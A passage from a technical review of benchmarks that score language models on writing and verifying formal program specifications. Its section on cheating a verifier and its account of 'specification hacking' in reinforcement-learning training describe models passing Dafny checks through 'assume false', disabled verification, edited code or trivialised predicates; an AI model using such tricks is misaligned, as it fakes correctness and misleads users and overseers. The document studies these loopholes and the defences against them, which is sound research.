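They also examined 50 cases where an accepted set of postconditions had missed a mutant. In 78%, the postconditions constrained the return value too weakly, and in 16% they left part of an object's state unconstrained. For a method that computes the distance between two points, Claude's postconditions required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the points coincide. One mutant started the running sum at one instead of zero. It survived because the result is still positive for two different points.

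### How the choice of mutants moves the score

Zhang and Zhai tested whether their results depended on particular mutants and concluded that the measure is stable. Removing any one of the 11 kinds of operator edit in each language changed the average full-rejection rate by at most 0.006. Removing a random half of the model-written mutants raised each model's score by about 0.01 or less.

That holds when the mutants that remain resemble the ones removed. Removing a whole family had a larger effect:

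| Model | All mutants | Without model-written mutants | Without operator mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.207 | 0.294 | 0.229 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.128 |

Removing mutants can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, but the size of the rise varies. Without the model-written mutants, Claude's score rises by more than 40% and GPT-5's lead over it shrinks from 0.048 to 0.015. Llama 4 had more trouble with the operator mutants. Adding a third family of faults might lower all of these scores again, but experiments on the existing two families can't show by how much.

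The benchmark also leaves out faults that no postcondition could catch. GPT-5-mini was shown the mutants and drafted a reference set of postconditions for each method. When its draft missed a mutant, two experts tried to write postconditions that caught it. They gave up on 87 of 297 Python methods (29%) and 24 of 234 Java methods (10%), and dropped those from the benchmark. Some of the dropped methods return an iterator, which a check would use up. Others write to a log, which a postcondition cannot check, or need a check so slow that the tests time out. Seventeen of the Python methods were dropped mainly because they were too long or intricate for the experts. The experts also removed 45 individual mutants from the methods they kept.

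Every remaining task therefore has a known perfect answer, so an impossible task cannot explain a low score. However, the scores only describe methods whose behaviour can be expressed in a postcondition. If every dropped Python method counted as a failure, all the full-rejection scores on the Python half would fall by 29%. The selection also favours methods that GPT-5-mini could handle, because those were kept automatically. Zhang and Zhai reply that the scoring never uses the reference postconditions, which rules out bias in grading but not in the selection of methods.

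Two of the removed mutants changed a method that finds the k points closest to an origin, but they still returned the right points, only in a different order. They had been counted as faults because the project's tests required one particular order. Keeping them would have penalised a postcondition for allowing a correct answer. The experts found them because GPT-5-mini's draft had not killed every mutant of that method. The experts did not review methods where the draft killed every mutant, so correct mutants of those methods could still be counted as faults.

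### Failed solutions and unfixed repositories

For CodeSpecBench, Chen and colleagues collected wrong outputs from models' failed attempts to solve programming problems. The function half of the benchmark has 2,494 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Three models proposed inputs, and the site's online judge sorted them into valid and invalid and supplied the correct outputs. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini then wrote solutions. Whenever a solution's output differed from the judge's, the input and the wrong output became a test that the postcondition must reject. Each problem has about 100 tests to accept and 118 to reject, including those for the precondition.

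These faults are more varied than one-line edits, but an output that differs from the expected one is not always wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the positions of two numbers that add up to a target, and the expected output is [1,2]. The problem statement sets no order, so [2,1] is also correct. If a solution returned [2,1], a plain comparison would mark it wrong, and a postcondition that correctly allowed both orders would fail for accepting that output.

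The repository half has 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests for 12 Python projects. The model sees the issue and the relevant files, and writes a precondition and a postcondition that wrap the function in question. These must hold while the fixed version runs its tests to pass acceptance, and must fail when the unfixed version runs the tests that expose the problem to pass rejection.

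| Model (published April 2026) | Functions: acceptance | Functions: rejection | Functions: both | Repositories: acceptance | Repositories: rejection | Repositories: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
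| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |

The best pass rates are 47.0% on functions and 20.2% on repositories. All four models did better at acceptance on functions and better at rejection on repositories.

On functions, the models tended to write specifications that were slightly too loose. GPT-5-mini's specifications rejected 95.5% of the individual wrong cases, but only 59.7% of the specifications rejected all of them, as a pass requires.

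Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal on repositories to specifications that are too strict or flawed. Judging by their error counts, flaws were the main cause. About 65% of Claude's failures were mechanical: the specification used a name it had not imported, had the wrong parameters, never ran, or broke the test run. The other 35% were too strict. For example, one specification compared `len(X)` with `len(y)`, which fails on sparse matrices because they do not support `len`.

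The numbers of tests probably matter as well. A repository specification must hold on about 123 tests of the fixed code but reject only about three on the old code. Those three all concern the problem described in the issue, which the model has been given. In one example from SymPy, an algebra library, the issue reports that a certain equation raises an error. The generated postcondition specifies the correct result for that exact equation, and for every other input it requires only that a successful result be a set. It could reject the old code while specifying almost nothing about what the function does. Pre-fix versions are the most realistic source of faults in these benchmarks, but with one fault per task they are a weak test of whether a specification is complete.

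### When the specification itself crashes

A specification that runs as code can crash, for example by reading a field missing from the result. The score depends on whether a crash counts as rejecting the result. Zhang and Zhai count only a violated condition as a kill. In 6% of the missed mutants they examined, the postcondition had crashed on the faulty result instead of reporting a violation. Agarwal et al. and Prasetya et al. also record crashes separately, so their benchmarks don't count a crash as a rejection either.

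Chen and colleagues do not state whether a crash counts as a rejection, and their figures only partly answer the question. On repositories, a specification that cannot run at all seems to get no credit. None of the specifications by Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, ran in the test system, and its rejection rate was 0%. A specification that loads properly but crashes when a test calls the function may be scored differently. On functions, Qwen3-1.7B rejected 78% of the wrong cases but accepted only 13% of the right ones. This could be because crashes were counted as rejections, or because the assertions were false most of the time.

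The combined pass rate is safer to quote than the rejection rate, because a specification that crashes on everything fails acceptance whether or not crashes count as rejections. Counting them as rejections could raise the pass rate only through specifications that crash on wrong behaviour and run normally on right behaviour, and those crashes are still useful to software testers.

### Inputs written to break programs

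Agarwal and colleagues took their wrong behaviour from people who were looking for it. On Codeforces, a programming-contest site, a contestant can "hack" a rival's solution that has passed the official tests by submitting an input meant to break it. The site checks whether the input is legal, runs the solution on it and judges the output. Verus-SpecBench, the set of 581 tasks behind Verus-SpecGym, turns each hack into tests for a precondition and a postcondition:

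| Verdict on the hack | The precondition must | The postcondition must |
|---|---|---|
| The input breaks the problem's rules | exclude the input | (no test) |
| The input is legal and the output is right | admit the input | allow the output |
| The input is legal and the output is wrong | admit the input | rule out the output |

This gives four sets of tests, which for an average problem contain 80 legal inputs, 21 illegal inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The official tests pair legal inputs with correct outputs, so they also belong to the two sets that a specification should accept. Agarwal and colleagues discarded inputs that were illegal only because they were malformed, such as a word in place of a number, because a parser would reject them before the precondition was checked.

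Hacks have two advantages over mutants. Their wrong outputs come from programs good enough to pass the official tests, so they tend to expose edge cases. Also, when a problem has several right answers, the site's checker marks an unusual one as right, so an unsuccessful hack can supply a right output that differs from the official one. A postcondition that allows only one answer may then fail acceptance.

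Specifications in Verus, the verifier for Rust, are logical formulas and not ordinary programs, so the evaluator needs more than one way to apply a test:

1. It puts the test's values into the specification and asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts them.
2. It also asks Verus to prove that the specification rejects them.
3. If neither proof succeeds, it translates the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it on the test.

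The third step turns a "for all" statement into a loop, which works only if the statement covers a bounded range. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus's translation tool to handle sets, maps and statements about several variables at once. The strongest models' postconditions often needed this step because they described relations too complicated for the solver to settle.

Each model worked as an agent that could run Verus, read the error messages and revise. It received three sample tests, all from the acceptance buckets, and had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

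| Model (published May 2026) | Passed the acceptance tests | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell the most when the rejection tests were included, from 77% to 58%. On acceptance alone, it scored nearly as high as Gemini. In one failure, the problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but Codex's postcondition checked only that the two numbers were not both even. A hack exposed this with the pair (3, 6). Another problem asked for four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula, but the postcondition required only that they form a rectangle.

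Preconditions can also be incomplete. One problem gives n rectangles and guarantees that at least n−1 of them share a point. Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that check the coordinates of each rectangle but omit this guarantee. A correct program that relies on the guarantee would fail verification.

The cost cap also affects the scores. Providers differ in speed and in how they charge for repeated text, so the same budget buys some models more attempts than others. In several buckets, most of the open models' failures were specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect their ability to write valid Verus. Codex's results also varied between runs. It solved 76% of the problems in at least one of three runs, but only 35% in all three.

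### Is a specification harder to write than the program?

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether Codex's specifications had failed because it could not solve the underlying problems. They looked at the failed specifications for problems where each input has a single correct output, so that tests can grade a program fairly. Codex's attempts at the code were available for 187 of these, and in 153 cases (82%) it had written a correct Python program.

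The comparison changes both the language and the task. Verus is much less common than Python, and 54 of Codex's 245 failed specifications did not compile. Chen and colleagues used Python for both tasks on their function problems and still found a large gap. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-32B solved 71% of the problems but wrote a passing specification for fewer than 20%.

Some of that gap arises because a precondition has to state every limit on the inputs, while a LeetCode solution can assume that the inputs are legal. Wrong types and ranges accounted for about half of the failed tests that Chen and colleagues analysed for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. These results show that being able to write code does not guarantee a good specification, but they are weaker evidence that models misunderstand what the programs are for.

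Agarwal and colleagues also used Codex to judge its own specifications, given the problem statement and a few tests. Of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, it labelled 49 (26%) correct. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a specification may well do so again when judging it, so a different model might have caught more of the errors. Codex also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed every test. Some of those rejections could be right, since passing the tests does not prove that a specification is faithful.

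### Whether more tests would help

The number of tests needed depends on how much they differ from each other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often a smaller suite would have caught their bad specifications, using the same counting as accept@k. If a specification passes P of the T tests in a bucket, k randomly chosen tests catch it with probability 1 − C(P, k)/C(T, k). For example, if it fails 4 of 80 tests, 20 tests would catch it 69% of the time. For most buckets, a few dozen tests caught nearly every specification that the full suite caught, but the bucket of correct outputs needed 50 to 75.

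The calculation uses only the benchmark's existing tests, so it cannot count wrong specifications that all of them miss. Prasetya and colleagues got some evidence on these by adding tests of a new kind. They started with 603 hand-written postcondition tests, which together covered every branch of every reference program. They then ran Pynguin, an automatic input generator, on the reference programs and on mutants made by changing their operators. An expert's postcondition labelled each output as right or wrong, so a mutant's output counted as wrong only if it violated that postcondition. This added 1,662 tests.

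Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the 24 models, with an average accept@1 of 0.78 across preconditions and postconditions. Of its postconditions that had passed the hand-written tests, 32 (9.6%) failed the new ones. That is well above the 1.1% that Endres and colleagues found by hand for GPT-4, though Prasetya and colleagues asked the models to specify a function's full behaviour, not just part of it.

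One task is to encode a string by shifting its letters and digits, replacing each run of spaces with a dash and leaving other symbols unchanged. Pynguin generated a test containing a vertical tab, which Python treats as white space. Some of Claude's postconditions required a dash, while the expert's required the character to stay unchanged. This was the only test those postconditions failed, and Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was ambiguous. Generated tests cover inputs that people would not think of, but the user may not have intended any particular behaviour for some of them.

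None of the 24 models solved a task to find the string with the longest "stutter", a run of one repeated letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 93% of the tests, but they also counted repeated digits.

### What execution and selection leave out

All four benchmarks can score only specifications that a computer can run. For Verus-SpecGym, that excludes statements over unbounded ranges, and Agarwal and colleagues also left out problems with decimal numbers because Verus could not reason about them. For at least 86% of the remaining problems, at least one model wrote a specification that ran and passed every test, so the restriction can explain only a small part of the failures. It matters more outside contests, because specifications meant for proofs commonly include statements about "every integer n", and no test run can check every integer.

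The benchmarks also favour code that is easy to test. Zhang and Zhai started with 10,000 popular repositories and got 941 of them to run automatically. They then kept only methods whose tests ran at least 90% of the lines, with a final average of 99%. Agarwal and colleagues required at least five tests in every bucket, which rules out problems with few hacks. Good tests make the scores more reliable, but much of the software that lacks a specification also lacks good tests. Even the 32 postconditions that Pynguin overturned had passed a suite with full branch coverage. Coverage measures which parts of a program the tests run, so a specification can still be wrong about untested inputs that take the same path as tested ones.

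## DafnyBench: verifier acceptance with the specification held fixed

DafnyBench, a 2024 benchmark by Loughridge and colleagues, scores language models on 782 programs using Dafny's verifier instead of tests. The model only has to restore deleted loop invariants and assertions. The preconditions and postconditions are already in the file, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can write them. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much a verifier's approval establishes when the model cannot choose the specification.

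### Where the programs come from

Loughridge and colleagues downloaded every public Dafny file on GitHub from before the end of 2023, about 15,000. Removing near-copies left about 5,000. Discarding the files that failed to verify and setting aside those from an earlier benchmark, Clover, left 1,112. Of these, 374 had no `ensures` clause and 459 had no invariants or assertions to delete. These two groups overlap, and dropping both left 556.

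DafnyBench also includes 62 textbook programs from Clover and 164 programs from Dafny-Synthesis, a set of short exercises that GPT-4 translated from Python. The deleted hints average 261 characters per program, with a maximum of about 6,000.

The filter checks that a postcondition exists, but not that it is any good. A file whose only postcondition is `ensures true` would pass.

### The fill-hints task

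Here is one of the programs, slightly shortened and with its hints removed. It searches a sorted array for a number x and returns x's position, or -1 if x is absent.

```
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{ forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q] }

method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures 0 <= r < a.Length ==> a[r] == x
  ensures r == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x
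{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while lo <= hi
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > x { hi := mid - 1; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny reports two errors. It cannot rule out that `a[mid]` reads outside the array, and it cannot prove the postcondition at `return -1`. Two lines under the `while` fix both:

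```
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi + 1 <= a.Length
    invariant x !in a[..lo] && x !in a[hi+1..]
```

The first line keeps `mid` inside the array. The second states that x is in neither of the two parts the search has ruled out. When the loop ends, `lo` equals `hi + 1`, so those two parts make up the whole array and x cannot be in it.

The model receives the stripped file, with nothing to mark where the hints used to be, and returns a complete program. Its answer counts as a success if it meets three conditions:

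1. Dafny verifies the file.
2. All the `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still there.
3. The file does not contain `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

A model gets up to ten attempts at each program. After a failure it receives Dafny's error message and tries again, and the run stops at the first success.

Ten attempts are easier to justify here than in nl2postcond, because the verifier picks out the attempt that worked.

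### Ways to cheat a verifier

The third condition bans two tricks that would make Dafny report zero errors on the program above even without invariants. `assume false` makes Dafny take a contradiction as given, and anything follows from a contradiction. `{:verify false}` turns off the verifier for the method it is attached to.

A model can also change the code. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, give an example in which the model changed the assignment `b := a+1` to `b := a`, which made the proof easier. They say DafnyBench's checks do not reliably catch such edits. Their tool uses Dafny's parser to strip the hints from the model's answer and rejects the answer if what remains differs from the original program.

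*SEVerA* (2026) measures how much breaking the no-change rule raises the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in DafnyBench's original loop on 710 of the programs, 84.0% of its answers verified, and 81.6% both verified and left the program unchanged. The model broke the rule in 8.2% of its answers, but most of those failed to verify, so they raised the score by only 2.4 points.

The specification can change even if the `requires` and `ensures` lines don't, because those lines can refer to definitions elsewhere in the file. In the binary search program, a model could keep `requires Sorted(a)` but redefine `Sorted` to be false for every array. No input would then satisfy the precondition, and the method would verify whatever its code did. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison would catch this, since the definition is part of the program.

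*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) guards against it in another way. The system first checks that every original clause survives, then searches the text for a longer list of banned constructs. The list includes every use of `assume`, since a program can pass by assuming the postcondition as easily as by assuming `false`. After Dafny has verified the file, a second model checks it for tricks that the fixed rules miss, such as a predicate rewritten to be trivially true. This review also has to catch any added `requires false`, because the clause check allows new clauses so that the generating model can specify helper methods.

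A safer approach is to prevent the model from editing the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related task, in which the model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof. The model returns only the text for certain marked gaps, and a script inserts it into the file. A model could still comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in one and closing it in the other. Bursuc and colleagues foresaw this, but none of the models tried it.

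### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Dafny proves 26.9% of the stripped programs without a model, because they never needed the hints. In June 2024, CodeLlama 7B reached 28.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 44.0%, GPT-4o 59.3%, GPT-4 Turbo 59.8% and Claude 3 Opus 67.8%. If Claude's successes include all the programs that needed no hints, it solved about 56% of the rest. Success rates were lower for longer programs and for those with more deleted text.

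Bursuc and colleagues reran the benchmark in September 2025 with the same prompts and success conditions as the original, allowing ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model, at 89.2%. The share of programs that were solved by at least one model was 96% according to the paper's text, or 96.8% according to its results table. A user could get this combined result by running all the models, because the verifier identifies the successful answer.

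Some of the scores are less reliable. GPT-5's 72.0% is low partly because the rerun limited the length of each answer, and GPT-5 often hit the limit while reasoning. Several models were tested on only some of the programs, as few as 278 in one case. Because the rerun kept the original conditions, its scores may also include a few successes in which the model had changed the code.

The highest score published since then is 92.7%, which Breen and colleagues reached in June 2026 using Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 20 attempts.

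| Date | Model and set-up | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No model | – | 26.9% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 67.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 85.2% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | All models together | 10 each | 96.8% |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 10 | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 1 | 54.6% |
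| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning, with AxDafny | up to 20 | 88.9% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 68.5% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | up to 20 | 92.7% |

All of these runs predate the models in use in December 2026, and there is little room left for a higher score.

Much of the progress seems to come from better use of error messages. The best models of 2024 solved about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and levelled off at around 65% after five. In 2026, GPT-5.5 also solved about 54% on its first attempt, but it gained another 34 points with feedback. The two studies used different prompts and checks, so the match on first attempts may be partly a coincidence, but these differences are less likely to explain GPT-5.5's larger gain from feedback.

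The software around the model also affects the score. When Banerjee and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, inside DafnyPro, it scored 86.2 points, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.1. About ten of those 86.2 points came from a list of eight general proof tips. One tip is to add `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]` after a loop, which states that an array equals its slice from start to end. Dafny sometimes needs this fact stated explicitly, even though it is obvious to a person.

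Banerjee and colleagues also found that in 70 of the 782 stripped programs, the script that deleted the hints had removed only part of them. When an invariant spanned several lines, for example, the script deleted only the first, so the file no longer compiled. A model can sometimes repair such a file by supplying the missing line, but that is not the task the benchmark describes. Fixing all 70 files raised the scores of two Claude models by nearly four points. Broken files therefore lowered the original scores while undetected code changes inflated them, and nobody has rescored the 2024 models with both problems fixed.

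### Weak specifications that are already in the file

Because the specification is fixed, a model cannot pass by replacing a hard postcondition with an easy one such as candidate A (`ensures true`). However, the benchmark does not guarantee that the fixed specification is a good one.

The binary search program has this flaw because its postcondition constrains r only when r is a valid position or -1. A method consisting of the single line `return -2;` would therefore satisfy it for every array, including those that contain x. A model that restores the two invariants still gets full credit for proving that the correct code meets this weak specification.

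How common this is across DafnyBench is uncertain, but in November 2026 Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, examined 218 methods from one of its sources, Dafny-Synthesis. They called a specification weak if they could find a second program that also verified against it but gave a different output on some valid input, as `return -2;` does for the binary search. By that test, 51 of the 218 (23%) were weak, including 19 that human reviewers had labelled strong. The 23% is only a rough guide for DafnyBench, because its 164 methods from Dafny-Synthesis are a different selection. The test also counts a specification as weak when the user would be happy with any of several outputs.

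Weak specifications are less of a problem in DafnyBench than in benchmarks where the model writes the code. DafnyBench supplies the code, so a weak postcondition only gives the model less to prove. For example, if the largest-element function had only B as its postcondition, the proof would no longer need the invariant `m in a`. When the model writes the code, it can satisfy a weak postcondition with a program that does nothing useful.

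Bursuc and colleagues found a Lean task with a specification that a wrong program can satisfy. The program was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. The empty list satisfies this because it contains no numbers, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number. The model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved it correct.

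To see how often specifications were at fault, they inspected by hand five random successful answers for each combination of language and data source. There were eight sources in Dafny, eight in Verus and nine in Lean, so the sample had at most 125 answers. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from English. Many of the weak Verus specifications came from automatic translation, while some of the weak Lean ones were already weak in the original source. In Dafny they saw no misbehaviour by the models, which gave trivial solutions where a weak specification allowed them.

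These percentages describe the code-writing task, not the fill-hints task, and DafnyBench was only one of the sources. They are also rough, because nine per cent of 125 is about 11 specifications and the sample gave a source with 62 tasks as much weight as one with several hundred. Still, they suggest that close to a quarter of the verified successes in that sample did not prove quite what the task's author intended.

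Training a model against a verifier makes the problem worse, because the training rewards any answer that passes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on programming problems with machine-written Dafny specifications. The share of its answers that verified rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems, which Tan calls specification hacking. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and added several rounds of feedback to the training, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This lower final figure is better evidence that the model learned to write working programs.

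### Answers in the training data

Most of DafnyBench's programs were public, with their hints in place, before Loughridge and colleagues collected them, so a model's GitHub training data may include the exact answers. The risk is greater than in nl2postcond, which had no published postconditions to recall. Loughridge and colleagues list the repositories they used and ask that models tested on the benchmark not be trained on them, but outsiders cannot check whether commercial models were. The complete programs have also been available in the benchmark's own repository since 2024.

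None of these studies measures how much memorisation raises the scores. On the first attempt, before seeing any error message, GPT-5.5 failed on about 45% of the programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on nearly a third. This suggests that the models are not simply reproducing memorised answers, but partial recall is still possible and could make a proof easier to repair.

Repetition within the benchmark is a related concern. Bursuc and colleagues turned DafnyBench into 443 Dafny tasks for their own benchmark and classed 42% of them as near-duplicates. Some of this repetition probably comes from splitting large files into several tasks. But many of the GitHub repositories are collections of coursework, and students often get the same exercises.

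### What the score says about writing specifications

Writing invariants and writing postconditions are overlapping skills because both use the same logical notation. Zhang and Zhai found that misuse of notation caused about half of the failures they examined in PostcondBench. A model that cannot write a valid invariant will probably struggle to write a valid postcondition, so a low score on DafnyBench would suggest weakness at both tasks.

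A high score is much weaker evidence. DafnyPro's proof tips improved results on many kinds of programs without any information about what those programs were for. Similarly, Bakšys and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs from their ATLAS pipeline, and its DafnyBench score stayed at about 56% when they left out the steps that check the quality of the specifications in the training data. They had expected this, because the benchmark supplies the specifications.

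The scores also depend heavily on error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24 points when it could retry after seeing Dafny's error messages. A model that writes a postcondition from an English description gets no such help with the hardest part of the task, working out what the user meant.

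## Verifier acceptance when the model writes the specification

DafnyBench gives the model a specification that it may not change. Other benchmarks let the model write the specification, so the model's output determines what has to be proved. They count a success when a verifier proves that the code meets that specification. Some supply finished code and have the model annotate it with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Others supply an English description, and the model writes both the specification and the code.

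### The four candidates under a verifier

Suppose a model has to write a postcondition for the correct largest-element function. The table compares the verifier's result for each candidate postcondition with the result of running that postcondition on the two lists used earlier, [2,5,3] and [4,1,2].

| Candidate | Two tests | Verifier, with suitable invariants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | passes | verifies | too weak |
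| B: m is at least every element | passes | verifies | too weak |
| C: B, and m occurs in the list | passes | verifies | right |
| D: B, and m occurs exactly once | passes | fails | too strong |

Neither list contains a tie, but a proof must also cover lists with ties, so D will not verify with any choice of invariants. The verifier cannot detect that A and B are too weak, because the code satisfies them.

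The weak candidates are also easier to get accepted, because B needs one fewer invariant than C, and A only requires the model to show that the loop stays inside the list.

A model can also make D verify by changing the precondition. If the precondition requires all elements to be different, the largest one occurs exactly once and the proof succeeds, but the specification excludes every list with a repeated element.

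Verus can accept a file even when its model-written specification allows wrong results. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for [1,2] and [3] it would allow [9]. Verus accepted the file. Across 762 tasks and five models, only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed three further checks without a warning: one for vacuous conditions, one using test cases and one using a reference specification.

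### Reasons a proof can fail

Even when the code is known to be correct, a proof can fail for several reasons. Of these, only a false specification misstates what the program does.

| Cause | Largest-element example | Wrong about the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is false for this code | D | yes |
| An invariant is missing or unsuitable | C without `invariant m in a` | no |
| The verifier cannot process the notation | C with a misspelled keyword | no |
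| The solver times out or returns "unknown" | C with a solver that gives up | no |

Some specifications are false even though they reflect a correct understanding of the program's purpose. *KBSpec* (Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that adds integers. The obvious postcondition is that the result equals the sum, but Java integers have a fixed size, so a large enough sum overflows. Unless a precondition limits the inputs, OpenJML correctly rejects the specification.

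In another of their examples, the function returns the difference between the largest and smallest elements of an array. The model wrote the postcondition with JML's `\max` and `\min`, which OpenJML does not fully support in proofs. An equivalent postcondition written with "for all" statements passed verification. Unsupported notation can account for a large share of failures. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026), 9 of 22 tasks given to GPT-5.4 ended in an error because the checker could not handle valid JML.

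A proof can fail because of a loop invariant even when the postcondition is right. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case very close to the running example, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to write a function that returns the smallest element of an array. The model's specification covered everything required. Its loop invariant was that the current minimum occurs somewhere in the part already searched, but OpenJML could not prove that this stays true from one pass to the next. The model then changed the code to store the position of the minimum as well, so that the invariant could refer to that position instead of only asserting that one exists, and the proof succeeded with the same specification.

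Timeouts depend heavily on the solver. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) ran GPT-5.2's annotations for C programs through several solvers. Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times and CVC4 8 times.

An acceptance rate therefore depends on a model's skill at both specifying and proving. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) estimates the size of each effect against a baseline in which each model verified its own specifications. Substituting human-written specifications raised the score by 5.08 percentage points, and having a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do the verification raised it by 3.05.

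### FormalBench

In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) introduced FormalBench, the largest benchmark of this kind for Java. It has 700 programs, compared with 120 in the earlier SpecGenBench, whose makers scored only whether the specifications verified. Le-Cong and colleagues started with 966 model-written programs, removed those that failed tests, and checked the rest by hand against their English descriptions. They also made 6,219 variants by rewriting the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

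The model annotates each program in JML, and OpenJML returns success, failure or unknown. Le-Cong and colleagues attribute most of the unknowns to specifications that lack the detail OpenJML needs to reach a conclusion. A failure can mean a syntax error, a postcondition that the solver could not prove, or a false specification.

With a plain prompt, the best models succeeded on about 10% of the programs. The best result, 16.6%, came from DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that included worked examples and broke the task into smaller steps. The completeness columns give the share of mutants that the specifications detected.

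| Model (2025) | Verified, plain prompt | Completeness, plain prompt | Verified, best prompt | Completeness, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 89.6% | 16.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 91.2% | 15.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 80.4% | 15.0% | 86.4% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 7B | 1.1% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 74.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.3% | 60.3% |

Syntax errors were the most common type of failure, and with the plain prompt about a quarter of the responses were not valid JML. Unsupported operators, such as the one for sums, were also frequent. These failures had little to do with understanding the programs. Unproved postconditions, unproved invariants and possible overflows together made up nearly 30% of failures. Programs with loops, which need invariants, had success rates below 10%.

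When the three strongest models could revise their work using advice tailored to each type of error, success rose from 16% to 20% and failure fell from over 50% to under 30%. About half of the revised specifications must therefore have ended as "unknown", so repair mostly turned failures into undecided cases.

Wang and Sun reported higher pass rates on FormalBench in June 2026. Their system, which looks up official documentation and lessons from earlier verifier feedback, improved on earlier methods by 14.7% to 32.3%. The 2025 scores are out of date but still useful for examining the benchmark's other measures.

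### Flip rates and completeness

The flip rate measures how much a model depends on the way a program is written. Le-Cong and colleagues took programs for which a model had produced a verified specification and asked the same model to specify rewritten versions of them. These specifications failed to verify for 27.2% of the rewritten versions with DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

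Some of those flips would probably have happened without any rewriting, because the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their answers partly random. Overall success rates fell much less, with DeepSeek-V3's going from 9.3% to 7.8%. Some variants must have succeeded where the original program had failed, and the flip rate doesn't count them.

The completeness rate is meant to catch weak specifications such as A and B. Le-Cong and colleagues run the verifier on mutants of each program, with the specification unchanged, and measure the share that no longer verify. To check the measure against human judgement, they had annotators label 20 generated specifications as complete or incomplete. The eight labelled complete averaged 0.91, and the 12 labelled incomplete averaged 0.77. The measure agreed substantially with the annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect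 agreement, 0 is no better than chance).

Twenty specifications is a small sample. On average, incomplete specifications still detect about three-quarters of the mutants, so GPT-4o's 80.4% is closer to their average than to the average for complete specifications.

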